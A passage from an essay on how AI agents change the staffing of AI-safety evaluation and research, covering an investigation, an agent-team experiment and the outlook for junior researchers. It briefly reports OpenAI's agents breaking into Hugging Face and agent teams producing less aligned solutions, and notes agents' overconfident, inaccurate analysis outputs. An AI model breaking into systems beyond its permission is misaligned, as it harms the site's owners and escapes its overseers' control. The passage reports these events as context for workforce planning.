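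Evaluation is a less encouraging example. After OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, with only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. One of the investigators wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The agents let three people examine far more than they could have read themselves, but with a higher risk of missing something important. Counting only the three people would therefore understate how much they covered, although the agents were less reliable than additional researchers would have been.

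Automation may also create work for evaluators. Anthropic's blog describes an experiment in which teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. If companies use more such teams, somebody has to check the teams' work. An institute planning its hiring could find out whether agents are reducing the number of people it needs by tracking how many assessments its staff complete, how long each takes and how many errors a second team finds.

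People now in training are the most exposed to this change. Hiring managers in the field expect demand for junior researchers who mainly run experiments to fall within two to five years, while demand grows for people who can choose good research questions and check the work of AI systems. If they are right, a fellow who finishes in December 2026 could count towards the supply of alignment researchers for years without ever joining the headcount.
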